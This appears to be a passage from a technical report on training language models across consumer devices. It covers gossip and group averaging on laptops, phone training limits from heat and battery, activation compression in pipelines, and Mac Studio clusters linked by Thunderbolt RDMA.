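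Workers can also spend less time waiting if they run Mix2 on only part of the model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues compared the predictions of each copy with those of the averaged model, and found that instability during training showed up much more clearly in the predictions than in the distance between parameters. The first two layers and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back were the most sensitive. Mixing only these parts, which contain 43 percent of the parameters, gave a perplexity of 19.15 and let the workers compute for 82 percent of the time at 200 Mbit/s.

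The simulator overestimates the bandwidth laptops would have, because devices on one radio channel share its capacity. The method still looks useful. With 500 seconds of training between exchanges, eight laptops could compute without a break. If they also average pseudo-gradients in pairs, they could compute 76 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for standard DiLoCo. In tests on models with 160 million parameters, with H = 100 and up to eight workers, most versions learned about as well as DiLoCo.

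In GASLoC, each device communicates only with a few random partners. According to the paper's abstract, it performs competitively with DiLoCo when devices take several local training steps between exchanges.

### When a lid closes

A failed gossip exchange leaves the copies a little further apart, whereas an all-reduce that loses a member has to start again. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues simulated a 5 percent failure rate and found that DiLoCo lost computing time at every connection speed. Background averaging lost time only when its retries no longer fitted into the training round, and mixing in pairs lost none. The simulation measured only time, not how much worse the model becomes when mixing repeatedly fails. The researchers write that training which fully tolerates failures "remains a challenge", particularly when many delays happen together.

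The shape of the network also affects how quickly the laptops reach agreement. If someone closes one of the eight laptops around the hall, the ring becomes a line of seven, λ₂ rises from 0.805 to 0.934, and cutting disagreement tenfold takes 34 rounds instead of 11. If a laptop in the middle of that line is then closed, the line splits into two groups that can no longer synchronise with each other.

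*Moshpit SGD*, by Ryabinin and colleagues, is a compromise between gossip and all-reduce. The devices form small groups, run an all-reduce within each, and then regroup. Nine laptops can be thought of as a grid of three rows and three columns:

A B C

D E F

G H I

The nine laptops first average within each row, then within each column. Since every column contains one laptop from each row, all nine end up with the exact average. If laptop E is closed during the first round, only D and F miss an exchange. Any remaining differences shrink in later rounds.

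The laptops can arrange the groups themselves. Each member of a group adds up a different piece of the model, and the number of that piece decides which group it joins next. Laptops that have just worked together therefore end up in different groups. They find their new partners through a distributed hash table, a lookup table stored across the participants.

Averaging in small groups is safer. If each laptop has a 5 percent chance of dropping out during an exchange, an exchange among all nine fails 37 percent of the time, and one among three fails 14 percent of the time. But small groups send more data over the shared radio channel. Two rounds in groups of three send 24 copies of the model, compared with 16 for a single all-reduce among nine, and take 476 seconds instead of 317 at 200 Mbit/s. Ryabinin and colleagues trained an image classifier 1.3 times as fast as with gossip methods, and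 a language model 1.5 times as fast on cheap cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any moment.

Diskin and colleagues used such groups in their volunteer runs and adjusted the group size to the failure rate. When many devices fail, the best size falls to two, which is gossip in pairs. They needed the groups because, with several hundred volunteers, at least one had network trouble in most rounds.

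### Joining and leaving with Hivemind

Hivemind, the open-source library that Diskin and colleagues used, lets devices join and leave fairly easily. In its default setting, the devices add up gradients at their own pace until the group has processed a target number of examples, then average the gradients and update the model. If one of four laptops leaves, the other three take longer to reach the target, but the batch size stays the same, so the learning rate doesn't need to change. The group loses only the work that the missing laptop had not yet shared.

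A device that joins late or falls behind downloads the current parameters and optimiser averages from another member. For the example model with Adam, this download is 1.5 GB and takes one minute at 200 Mbit/s. If an exchange hangs, Hivemind cancels it after a set time and the device may continue with its own gradients. The default limit is 60 seconds, which is too short even for three laptops exchanging full gradients over a shared channel. The documentation recommends a limit of about twice the normal duration of an exchange, which would be about four minutes for four laptops. It also warns that recovery from a failure can take a minute or two.

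Diskin and colleagues used this approach successfully with 40 volunteers, who trained a Bengali language model on 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 active at once, along with 16 rented cloud machines. The model was ready after eight days, 1.8 times as fast as on eight data-centre chips, and it learned almost exactly as much from each step. It had only about 17 million parameters, and each device used about 15 Mbit/s on average. A group of laptops could manage that, at least while few devices share the channel.

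Radio links can also lose part of a message. Ordinary Wi-Fi connections resend what is missing, which takes time. Applications that skip resending to avoid delays often fill the gaps with the receiver's own parameters, so a neighbour whose messages arrive half complete has half the influence it should. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links*, Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2026) double that neighbour's weight to correct for this, and also give less weight to old messages. In simulations with 20 and 80 devices and 10 to 50 percent of the data lost, their method did consistently better than earlier ones. For a few laptops on a table, resending is probably simpler.

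### What still needs a coordinator

Gossip removes the coordinator from the exchange of updates, but somebody still has to choose the model, the text and the settings, and start the first device. In Hivemind's *Quick Start*, the first device creates the lookup table and prints its address, which the user copies to the second. After that, newcomers can use any member's address, so the first device no longer has a special role. A group on a local network could avoid copying addresses by hand by using the same kind of discovery as AirTrain.

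Someone also has to decide who may join. Diskin and colleagues kept a list of approved participants, and a group that admits strangers also needs to check their updates. The Diskin runs depended on a few "backbone" machines with stable connections, which helped newcomers join, saved the model and recorded progress. At least one always had to be online, though a cheap server without a graphics processor was enough. For a group in one room, a laptop that stays plugged in could fill this role.

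Saving the model is slightly awkward with gossip because there is no single current version. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues average all the copies at the end of training. Lian and colleagues note that saving one device's copy is also safe, since the copies converge. So if the group breaks up early, any laptop that stays open has a usable model.

Larger systems may have good reasons to keep a coordinator. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a syncer decides which updates to merge and when, which works well inside one company. Hewa Koneputugodage argues that a syncer does not suit a decentralised group, because the members would have to agree on each of its decisions and then send the result to everybody.

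### Adding numbers in the air

In all these methods, devices on one channel take turns, because overlapping radio signals garble each other. Over-the-air computation uses the overlap to add numbers. If two devices transmit at the same moment with wave strengths of 3 and 2, a receiver can measure 5. The airtime for adding up gradients then hardly depends on the number of devices, so eight laptops could share one time slot instead of using eight.

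However, the waves have to arrive in step. If the second wave arrives half a cycle late, the two partly cancel and the receiver measures 1. At 5 GHz, a wave travels three centimetres in half a cycle. Şahin (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Distributed Phase Synchronization for Coherent Signal Superposition*, explains that the receiver cannot correct the shifts afterwards, because each signal has a different shift and only the mixture arrives. The transmitters must correct their signals in advance.

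In Şahin's method, each radio exchanges short test signals with a base station to measure the shift in both directions. The alignment then decays, mainly because no two radios run at exactly the same frequency. If an error of up to 20 degrees is allowed, the alignment lasts for 80 to 200 symbols in the simulations, or roughly 1.5 to 4 milliseconds, before the radios have to align themselves again. A 20-degree error reduces a signal's contribution by about 6 percent. Şahin demonstrated the method with two transmitting radios and simple test signals.

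*Timely Parameter Updating in Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025) describes a small experiment in which two devices and a server, about 1.5 metres apart, trained a network with 109,402 parameters to recognise handwritten letters. For each selected part of the gradient, each device sent only a plus on one frequency or a minus on another, and the server took whichever was stronger. This kind of vote does not require the waves to be in step, but it still needs precise timing, so each radio had a special synchronisation circuit. With only two devices, every disagreement is a tie, decided by the stronger signal. The design still uses a central server, and this report's example model is more than 1,000 times larger than the network in the experiment.

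Other researchers are trying to relax the requirements. Wen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Coherent Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, avoid constantly measuring the state of each radio link, and come close to the performance of ordinary federated averaging on two small image collections. Ghozzy, Seif and colleagues (2026), in *When Phase Doesn't Matter*, propose a receiver that does not need to match the transmitters' frequency. They tested it only in simulation, and the transmitters must still align with one another.

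Ordinary phones and laptops cannot do any of this. Their Wi-Fi chips wait for a free channel before sending, and they send data as coded packets, which collide when they overlap instead of adding together. An app can choose what data to send but cannot control the shape or exact timing of the wave. Both experiments used software-defined radios, which let researchers reprogram the signal processing, and Şahin also had to modify the radios' internal circuits. As of June 2025, no communication standard or commercial product used the technique. Şahin has submitted a feasibility study to the group that develops the Wi-Fi standard, but even if the standard eventually includes the technique, people would probably need new devices.

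## Phones as training devices: an iPhone running part of a network

Phones have fast processors, but an app can use only part of a phone's memory, so many phones cannot train a whole model. Pipeline parallelism gives the phone only some of the layers. Chen (2025), in *iOS as Acceleration*, split an image-recognition network between an old desktop computer and an iPhone, which cut the time per batch by up to 44 percent. However, the two devices exchanged data through a USB cable, and Chen timed only 20 batches in each test. A phone that trains for hours over a radio link is likely to do worse.

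### A desktop and an iPhone

Chen, an independent high-school researcher, split a ResNet-34 network between a desktop with a 2013 Intel processor and an iPhone. The desktop ran the earlier layers and sent their activations to the phone. The phone ran the remaining layers, calculated the error, and sent back the gradients that the desktop needed for its backward pass. Each batch had 128 images.

| Computer | Time per batch alone | With an iPhone 11 Pro | With an iPhone 16 |
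|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 desktop | 13.1 s | 10.2 s (22% less) | 7.3 s (44% less) |
| 2023 MacBook, main processor only | 9.0 s | not tested | 6.7 s (25% less) |

The desktop was easy to improve on. By Chen's figures, the iPhone 16's peak speed is about 30 times the desktop's, yet adding the phone made training only 1.8 times as fast. The MacBook ran without its graphics processor (GPU), which would normally do most of the computation, so an iPhone might not speed up a MacBook that uses its GPU.

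A radio link would also have reduced the saving. If the images had the standard size of 224 × 224 pixels, the desktop sent the iPhone 16 about 51 MB of activations per batch and received as much back. At the running example's 200 Mbit/s, the two transfers would take 4.1 seconds. A batch could take up to 11.4 seconds, depending on how much they overlap with computing, and the saving could shrink from 44 to 13 percent.

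The 20 batches took two and a half minutes with the iPhone 16 and a little over three with the iPhone 11 Pro, hardly long enough for a phone to get hot. Chen therefore ran a separate eight-minute test of 30 batches, with more of the layers on the iPhone 11 Pro. iOS reported the first rise in heat after about three minutes and a second about a minute later. The time per batch rose from 15.3 to 16.9 seconds. Both times were slower than the 13.1 seconds the desktop took alone, because Chen had deliberately overloaded the phone.

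### Idle time in a pipeline

In a pipeline, the phone waits for the desktop's activations, and then the desktop waits for the phone's gradients. Chen reduced this waiting by splitting each batch into eight micro-batches of 16 images, so the desktop could process the next micro-batch while the phone processed the previous one.

Suppose p equally fast devices process m micro-batches, and each device takes one turn per micro-batch. The last device starts p − 1 turns late, so a pass takes m + p − 1 turns, and each device is busy for m of them:

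idle share = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

Two devices are idle half the time with one micro-batch and 11 percent of the time with eight. Five devices need 32 micro-batches to get down to 11 percent.

A device may have to store activations for many micro-batches at once, so its memory limits how many can be in progress (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023, *SWARM Parallelism*). Smaller micro-batches also mean more messages, each with its own delay.

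The formula leaves out the time spent sending data and assumes that the devices finish their turns at the same time, which is hard to arrange when one is a phone. In Chen's test, the iPhone 11 Pro was idle 31 percent of the time and the desktop 2 percent. This was still the fastest way Chen found to split the layers between the devices.

### Hours of training on one iPhone

*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports measurements of complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. The phone trained only an adapter for SmolLM3-3B, a language model with three billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Each of the longest runs used one person's product reviews to train the model to predict how many stars that person would give. The five reviewers had each written between 405 and 987 reviews, and the phone went through each person's reviews three times.

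The phone has 12 GB of memory, but iOS shut down the app when it used about 6 GB. Recomputing activations during the backward pass kept the peak at 4.1 GB for texts of 1,024 tokens. Without recomputation, iOS stopped the training at 512 tokens. Training all of a model's parameters takes 12 bytes per parameter, so 6 GB is enough for at most 500 million parameters, before counting activations.

Heat cut the phone's speed from 166 tokens per second to a steady 83 to 89, with half of the loss in the first six minutes. A phone left idle recovered nearly all its speed within six minutes, but scheduled breaks reduced the total work done. Pausing for one second after every step reduced it by 8 to 9 percent, and resting for two minutes after every ten minutes reduced it by 11 to 12 percent.

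The results of Chen's short tests may therefore be too favourable. The iPhone 11 Pro was busy for 141 of the 204 seconds that 20 batches took. At half speed it would need 282 seconds for the same work, while the desktop alone needs 262.

The phone used about 4 watts, or 0.04 joules per token, so a full battery was enough for about 1.3 million tokens. Training on the 405 reviews took 1.74 hours and 47 percent of a charge. With 987 reviews, the battery ran out a little over halfway through.

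By these figures, the hot phone sustains roughly 1.5 trillion FLOP per second at 85 tokens per second, compared with 5 trillion for the example laptop. Each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, because adapter training skips the gradients of the frozen parameters but recomputing activations adds back about as much arithmetic. Training the 124-million-parameter example on 3 billion tokens would take the phone 17 days and about 95 full charges, so it would have to stay plugged in.

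Software also slowed training. The phone reads the frozen parameters in one order during the forward pass and another during the backward pass. Apple's MLX contained a fast GPU routine, or kernel, for the backward order, but never used it. The kernel also looked up parameters in the wrong places and could read beyond the end of a matrix. After Geyko and colleagues repaired it, a run that had taken 2.55 hours took 1.74 hours and used a third less energy. MLX now includes the repair. Nine of the ten other software packages they examined had no such kernel, so phones may be able to train faster than most current software allows.

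An iPhone also has to keep the training app open with the screen on. iOS cuts off the app's access to the GPU within seconds of the user switching to another app. The owner therefore can't use the phone for much else during training, and answering a message could remove the phone from a group.

In a test of choosing tags for films, the model was almost as accurate with adapters trained on the phone (48.6 percent) as with adapters trained on a server (48.8 percent). An adapter takes up only a few megabytes, so several phones could exchange adapters by radio in about a second. For this kind of training, heat and battery life are more serious obstacles than the wireless link.

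### Android phones

Android is less restrictive. Geyko and colleagues note that it lets some work continue in the background and gives apps a forecast of how close the phone is to overheating. But the published results come from a wide range of phones and software, and some are much slower than the iPhone 17 Pro.

In *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*, Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters, almost the same size as the running example, for 100 steps. A phone with a Snapdragon 888 processor took 3,510 seconds, about seven times as long as the 480 seconds on a laptop with Apple's M2 Pro, and used nearly five times as much energy. The laptop reached only about 1.3 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 5 trillion in the running example, so the example may overestimate the speed of laptops too.

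MobileFineTuner adapts language models on Android phones using only the main processor. To save memory, it keeps parameters that are not in use in the phone's storage and loads them when needed. It also slows down when the battery is low. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 students used the software for three months in a health app. Each student's phone trained alone, adapting a model with 500 million parameters to that student's smartwatch records.

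*Confidant* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is closer to what a group of friends might try. It divided BERT, an older language model, among three Android phones that exchanged activations as ordinary web requests. The pipeline was up to 3.84 times as fast as a single phone. Three identical phones could hardly be more than three times as fast as one, but these phones differed, so the 3.84 figure presumably compares the group with the slowest phone.

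Using several processors inside each phone raised the maximum speedup to 8.03 times. This made even a single phone up to 4.5 times as fast, so only part of the gain came from the phones working together. Average memory use fell by 45 percent rather than two-thirds, because each phone had to keep several versions of its parameters for batches still in progress. The researchers fine-tuned an already trained model and called their results preliminary.

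### What a pipeline sends by radio

Suppose a pipeline splits a model that represents each token as 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a sequence of 1,024 tokens produces

1,024 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 4.2 MB

of activations at each boundary between devices. This takes 0.17 seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s, and the gradients take another 0.17 seconds on the way back. The table compares this with the running example for two laptops. It assumes enough micro-batches to make idle time negligible, and it ignores memory limits.

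| Model | Computing time per sequence, one laptop | Computing time on each of two laptops | Radio time per sequence | Speed compared with one laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, width 768 | 0.15 s | 0.08 s | 0.13 s | 1.2× |
| 3 billion parameters, width 2,048 | 3.7 s | 1.8 s | 0.34 s | 2× |

The larger model is better suited to the wireless link, even though it sends more data. Doubling a layer's width doubles the size of its activations but roughly quadruples the arithmetic per token, because its matrices have four times as many numbers. The devices therefore spend more time computing for every megabyte they send. Ryabinin and colleagues call this general pattern the square-cube law.

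A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters and therefore needs about 72d² FLOP per token in training. Sending one token's activations and gradients across a boundary takes 4d bytes. A device that holds L layers thus performs

72d²L/4d = 18dL FLOP per byte

The example laptop can perform 200,000 FLOP in the time the radio takes to send one byte. For two laptops, the link stops being the bottleneck once the width times the number of layers on each laptop exceeds about 11,000. The small model, with six layers per laptop, reaches only 4,600, so the link is still its bottleneck. For two hot iPhones the threshold is about 3,300, because they compute more slowly, which leaves more time to send data.

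Ryabinin and colleagues tested layers of different widths on data-centre chips connected at 500 Mbit/s, with one layer per chip. The chips were busy 18 percent of the time with layers of width 768, 32 percent with 4,096, and 82 percent with 12,288. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced this to 3 percent at width 768 and 60 percent at width 12,288, so delay also slows wide layers proportionally less.

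The SWARM system also handles devices of different speeds. Several devices hold the same layers, and each micro-batch goes to the one that has spent the least time on earlier work, so a device that is twice as fast receives twice as many micro-batches. If a device disappears, another with the same layers takes over. In the main experiment, SWARM trained a model with one billion parameters on 400 cheap cloud machines, using 8-bit activations to halve the traffic.

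A group of phones in one room would also have to share the radio channel. Eight phones with 6 GB each could barely hold the parameters, gradients and optimiser averages of a three-billion-parameter model. But each sequence would cross seven boundaries between phones and take 2.4 seconds of airtime, longer than the 1.5 seconds each phone spends computing.

### Compressing activations

Compressing activations is riskier than compressing gradients. Error feedback can add what a device leaves out of a gradient to the next update, but the missing part of an activation can't be added to the next activation, which belongs to different text. A distorted activation also distorts the output of the next layer. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that these errors build up from device to device and also affect the gradients coming back.

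Pluralis Research, the company behind Factored Gossip DiLoCo, found a way to compress activations without losing information. If the second number in a pair is always twice the first, one device can send only the first and the other can calculate the second. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), originally called *Protocol Models*, builds a similar rule into the model.

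In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the activations it received. The activations X at any boundary are therefore the starting values for the tokens and their positions, plus everything the layers have added so far. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict the matrices that produce these additions, so that every addition is a combination of the same k patterns. All devices store the patterns in a matrix U, along with a fixed set of starting values E, which they can look up from the tokens. The sender calculates

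c = (X − E)U

and the receiver recovers the activations exactly:

X = cUᵀ + E

The trainable part of the starting values has to follow the same k patterns. With k = 40 and a width of 4,096, the sender transmits 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096, about 100 times fewer. The same method compresses the gradients on the way back. Every 500 steps, the system adjusts the patterns slightly and sends the new ones to all devices.

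With a two-billion-parameter model on simulated 80 Mbit/s links, compression raised training speed from 36 to 592 tokens per second, compared with 603 on a 100 Gbit/s network. Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model across four regions of the world, over links as slow as 60 Mbit/s, about as fast as in a single region. Without compression, the same arrangement was 13 times slower.

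The restriction could still limit what a model learns in a longer run. In a test of 640-million-parameter models trained on 12 billion tokens, the compressed model did slightly better than the ordinary one. But *ResBM* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the subspace model's disadvantage appears to grow during training. That method compresses only at the boundaries between devices and leaves the other layers unrestricted, and its disadvantage stayed about constant.

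Pluralis has used its method in a public run on consumer graphics cards. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens in a little over three weeks, many of them with connections slower than 100 Mbit/s. The system at first gave new devices work immediately to measure their speed, and slow newcomers held everyone up, as an old phone would in a group of laptops. Moving them to the back of the queue solved this.

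Such compression would help phones, but not enough for them to train large models from scratch. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 0.17-second transfer to less than 2 milliseconds, about the same as the delay on a direct Wi-Fi link. Only computing speed would then limit the eight phones, which could process about 670 tokens per second. At that rate, training the three-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens of text per parameter would take almost three years.

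### When a phone helps

If a phone has enough memory for the whole model, it can join two laptops as a third DiLoCo worker. The model in the running example needs about 3 GB before activations, which rules out the iPhone 11 Pro, where an app gets about 2 GB. An iPhone 17 Pro could train it with small batches. If the laptops take 500 one-second steps per round, the phone takes as many steps as it can in those 500 seconds.

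| Group | Steps per second, full updates at 200 Mbit/s | Steps per second if exchanges took no time |
|---|---|---|
| Two laptops | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Two laptops and a Snapdragon 888 phone | 1.76 | 2.04 |
| Two laptops and a hot iPhone 17 Pro | 1.99 | 2.30 |

The Snapdragon phone completes fewer than 20 steps while each laptop takes 500. It slows the group by 5 percent because its updates take up more time on the shared channel than its computing saves. The iPhone speeds the group up by 7 percent, but a third copy of the model makes DiLoCo learn a little less from the same text, which could cancel the gain. With well-compressed updates, the iPhone would probably be worth adding, but the benefit would be small. The Snapdragon phone would speed the group up by less than 2 percent at best, which hardly justifies including it.

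In a pipeline, a phone that slows down can make training slower than it would be on a laptop alone. Suppose the laptop sustains 5 trillion FLOP per second and a cold iPhone 3 trillion. Giving the phone three-eighths of the work lets both finish in 63 percent of the time the laptop would need alone. If heat then halves the phone's speed, its share takes 125 percent of the laptop-only time. Confidant is designed to measure each device's speed periodically and move layers between devices to compensate. Even with the best split, training with the hot phone would be at most 1.3 times as fast as on the laptop alone.

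If a model is slightly too large for the laptop, a phone with 4 GB to spare could take the last few layers, and slow training may be better than none. The layers should be wide enough to keep radio time short, and the phone should be plugged in and not needed for anything else. Another laptop, if available, would almost always be a better addition.

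## Mac Studios joined by Thunderbolt cables

With a fast enough cable, Macs can synchronise after every training step. In *Towards Training Private LLMs*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) connected two Mac Studios, Apple's high-end desktop computers, with one Thunderbolt 5 cable and measured an all-reduce speed of 10.7 Gbit/s. At that speed, the Macs could combine gradients for the 124-million-parameter example in about 0.4 seconds, compared with 40 seconds over the radio link. If each step took one second to compute, they would process text about 1.5 times as fast as one Mac, or nearly twice as fast if they kept computing during the exchange.

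### From one Mac's memory to another's

When a program sends data over an ordinary network connection, the operating system copies the data, splits it into packets and passes them to the port. The receiving computer does the same in reverse. These steps take processor time and add delay. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids most of this by having the Thunderbolt controller, the hardware that runs the port, copy data from the sending program's memory directly into memory set aside by the receiving program.

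Apple introduced RDMA over Thunderbolt in macOS 26.2, for Macs with Apple chips and Thunderbolt 5 ports. According to Apple's developer note *TN3205*, the feature supports only sending and receiving, so one Mac cannot write into another's memory on its own. The receiving program must first prepare a space of the right length, or the transfer fails.

The main benefit of RDMA is a shorter delay. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling reports that RDMA cut the delay from 300 microseconds to less than 50. Huang and colleagues measured 21 microseconds for a small message, compared with 211 over the Mac Studio's built-in 10-gigabit Ethernet port.

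Such delays matter for tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the devices, but not for sending a full gradient. In the running example, tensor parallelism takes 48 exchanges per batch and about 450 MB in total for six sequences. The exchanges would take 36 seconds by radio. Over one Thunderbolt cable, they would take roughly a third of a second, so two Macs would train even this small model slightly faster than one. Tensor parallelism could also let them train a model too large for either Mac's memory.

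Some laptops can use RDMA too. In the developer forum thread *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference*, an Apple engineer confirms that it works between an M5 Pro MacBook Pro and an M3 Ultra Mac Studio.

### Mesh or ring

An RDMA connection joins only the two Macs at the ends of a cable. If data has to go further, a program on the Mac in between must forward it. Apple's open-source library JACCL does this forwarding and provides operations such as all-reduce. Apple's MLX uses JACCL to train and run models on several Macs.

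In a mesh, a cable connects every pair of Macs, so n Macs need n(n − 1)/2 cables (six for four Macs) and n − 1 ports each. Macs with three Thunderbolt ports can therefore form a mesh of at most four, and Apple recommends a ring for five. Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues, engineers at the film-sound company Skywalker Sound, put the limit for a mesh at about six Macs in *MCCL* (2026).

Each Mac in a ring connects only to its two neighbours, so data may have to pass through several machines, but a Mac with six ports can run three cables to each neighbour. Apple explains the choice between a ring and a mesh by splitting the time a message takes into a fixed delay and a transfer time that grows with the message's size. Small messages benefit from a mesh's shorter routes, and large ones from a ring's greater bandwidth. On Macs wired as a mesh, JACCL can send data as a mesh or as a ring, and it chooses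 based on the operation and the size of the message.

The user starts a job from any computer that can reach the Macs over a local network, such as a MacBook on the same Wi-Fi. The Macs then exchange their updates over the cables.

### Apple's fine-tuning demonstration

In its June 2026 developer talk, Apple fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, a nine-billion-parameter language model. One M3 Ultra Mac processed about 180 tokens per second, and four together processed about 600, or 3.3 times as many. Each Mac held a copy of the model and worked on four examples per batch.

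The Macs trained only an adapter, so they had little data to exchange. Apple does not give the adapter's size, but if it had 10 million parameters, its 32-bit gradient would be 40 MB. A cable carrying 20 Gbit/s could send that in 16 milliseconds. Even over the shared radio channel, an all-reduce among four Macs would take less than ten seconds. The demonstration is evidence that the software works, but it hardly tests the cables. Something other than data transfer probably causes most of the shortfall in speed, perhaps Macs with short examples waiting for one with a long example.

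### Training all nine billion parameters

Huang and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the Macs had to exchange full gradients. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to four Mac Studios, each with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. In each step, every Mac processed one text of 17,408 tokens, which took 66 seconds on a single machine.

One Thunderbolt 5 cable between two Macs carried only about 20 Gbit/s of its nominal 80 Gbit/s. Six cables between the same Macs carried about 100 Gbit/s. Huang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to Apple's hardware and operating system.

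An all-reduce is slower than a simple transfer, partly because the Macs also have to add the gradients. When a single processor thread managed all six cables, it reached only 15.6 Gbit/s. Huang and colleagues then changed JACCL to cut each message into chunks of 4,096 bytes, spread them over the cables and give each cable its own thread. This raised the all-reduce speed to 53.6 Gbit/s, five times that of one cable.

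A 32-bit gradient for nine billion parameters is 36 GB. Sending one copy takes

36 GB × 8 / 20 Gbit/s ≈ 14 seconds

over one cable, compared with 24 minutes at 200 Mbit/s by radio. A complete exchange takes longer. With four Macs and one cable between each pair, the all-reduce ran at 5.6 Gbit/s, which works out at 51 seconds. Two cables per pair would cut that to about 25 seconds. If four machines shared the radio channel, they would need 2.4 hours.

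The researchers' other improvement was to overlap the exchange with computing. The last layer's gradient is ready first, so the Macs' main processors can start exchanging it while the GPUs work on the earlier layers.

| Macs | Cables per pair | All-reduce speed (Gbit/s) | Time per step, no overlap | Time per step, overlap | Tokens per second, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | 66 s | – | 264 (nothing to overlap) |
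| 2 | 1 | 11 | 100 s | 74 s | 472 |
| 2 | 6 | 54 | 71 s | 71 s | 492 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 109 s | 76 s | 684 |
| 3 | 3 | 22 | 80 s | 73 s | 717 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 122 s | 90 s | 776 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 95 s | 74 s | 936 |

With two Macs that already use overlap, adding five cables raises the speed by only 4 percent. With four Macs, overlap and extra cables both help. Together they raise the speed from 571 to 936 tokens per second, which is 3.5 times the speed of one Mac.

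The all-reduce slows down as more Macs join, even though every pair has its own cable. In the version of JACCL that Huang and colleagues describe, each Mac sends its whole gradient to every other Mac, so each of four Macs must receive and add up three full gradients. In a ring all-reduce, each would receive only one and a half gradients' worth of data. JACCL's automatic choice between mesh and ring might therefore improve on these results, at least for the runs without overlap.

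Devices linked by radio could not synchronise this model after every step. Even with 500 local steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo, they would spend about a fifth of their time communicating.

### Macs compared with an H100

Huang and colleagues also compared the Macs with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. The prices are their approximate figures.

| | Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | One H100 card | Server with eight H100s |
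|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,000 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Memory | 512 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
| Memory per $1,000 | 51 GB | 2.7 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Peak speed, 32-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | 28.3 | 67.3 | 538.4 |

With texts of 2,048 tokens, one H100 processed 1,045 tokens per second and four Mac Studios together processed 1,210. One H100 was therefore about as fast as three and a half Macs. Four H100s processed 3,830 tokens per second.

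The Macs and the H100 card cost similar amounts per unit of speed. The Macs processed about 30 tokens per second for every $1,000, and the H100 about 35. But the card needs a server around it, and if it is priced at an eighth of the eight-chip server, its figure drops to 28.

The comparison may favor the Macs, because the paper's peak speeds and memory estimates are for 32-bit arithmetic. Companies usually train language models with 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips process much faster than 32-bit ones. Sasso and colleagues found that switching to 16 bits sped up large matrix multiplications on an M4 Max Mac only from 13.4 to 15.1 trillion FLOP per second. When they trained an image model, an A100, the H100's predecessor, was 1.7 times as fast as the Mac at full 32-bit precision and 5.5 times as fast with TF32, a less precise Nvidia format.

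The Macs have a clear advantage in memory. Fine-tuning the nine-billion-parameter model on a text of 16,384 tokens takes at least 215 GiB in 32-bit arithmetic, even with a simple optimiser that stores no running averages. This fits easily in one Mac Studio. An H100 has 80 GB, so using H100s would require splitting the work among several chips or using slower methods that need less memory.

A chip can lose its speed advantage if the model doesn't fit in its memory. In *Profiling Apple Silicon Performance for ML Training*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared older Macs with consumer and workstation graphics cards. The Macs were generally slower when the model fitted in the card's memory. A version of GPT-2 with about 1.6 billion parameters needed slightly more than the 24 GB on an RTX 4090, so the computer had to keep moving data between the card and main memory. As a result, the 4090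 trained the model more slowly than an M2 Ultra Mac did, despite having three times the Mac's peak speed.

A Mac cluster therefore suits an organisation that wants to fine-tune a fairly large model on long private documents and can wait for the result. For pretraining, which takes far more computation, the H100's speed will usually matter more.

### EXO's optimiser

EXO Labs also looked for ways to use the Macs' large memory. Van der Ouderaa, Baioumy and colleagues introduced an optimiser called KPOP in *Towards Large Scale Training on Apple Silicon* (2025) and used it to train language models on clusters of 2 to 16 Macs.

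Adam treats parameters as unrelated, although those in the same layer often need to change together. KPOP measures how the layer's inputs vary together, and does the same for the gradients at its output. From these measurements it works out two sets of axes, Q and R, along which the variation is roughly independent. It then rewrites the layer's gradient G in terms of those axes:

G′ = QᵀGR

KPOP runs Adam on G′ and converts the resulting update back to the original parameters. For a square layer, Q and R each contain as many numbers as the layer, so the method uses considerably more memory than Adam. The extra memory is easier to spare on a Mac than on most graphics cards.

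Cohere Labs' *KPOP* (2025), a summary of a talk by van der Ouderaa and Beton, reports that the KPOP optimiser needed fewer steps and less total time than AdamW. On eight H100s, it came close to the best optimisers in a benchmark for training a small GPT model quickly. A variant called TopKPOP keeps only the most important axes, which saves memory and reduces the data the Macs must exchange.

The models trained on Macs were much smaller than the paper's title might suggest. Sasso and colleagues report that 16 Mac minis in a Thunderbolt ring trained a model with only 1.7 million parameters. Its 32-bit gradient is about 7 MB, or one seventieth the size of the gradient in the running example.

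### MCCL: from two Macs to 24

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has no built-in way for Macs to exchange gradients directly from their GPUs. MCCL, an open-source add-on, provides one. Its early README, mps-ddp's *MCCL*, cautioned against expecting faster training. Two processes were usually slower than one GPU, and in a test of a model with about 96 million parameters, they handled about 23 examples per second, compared with 60 on one GPU.

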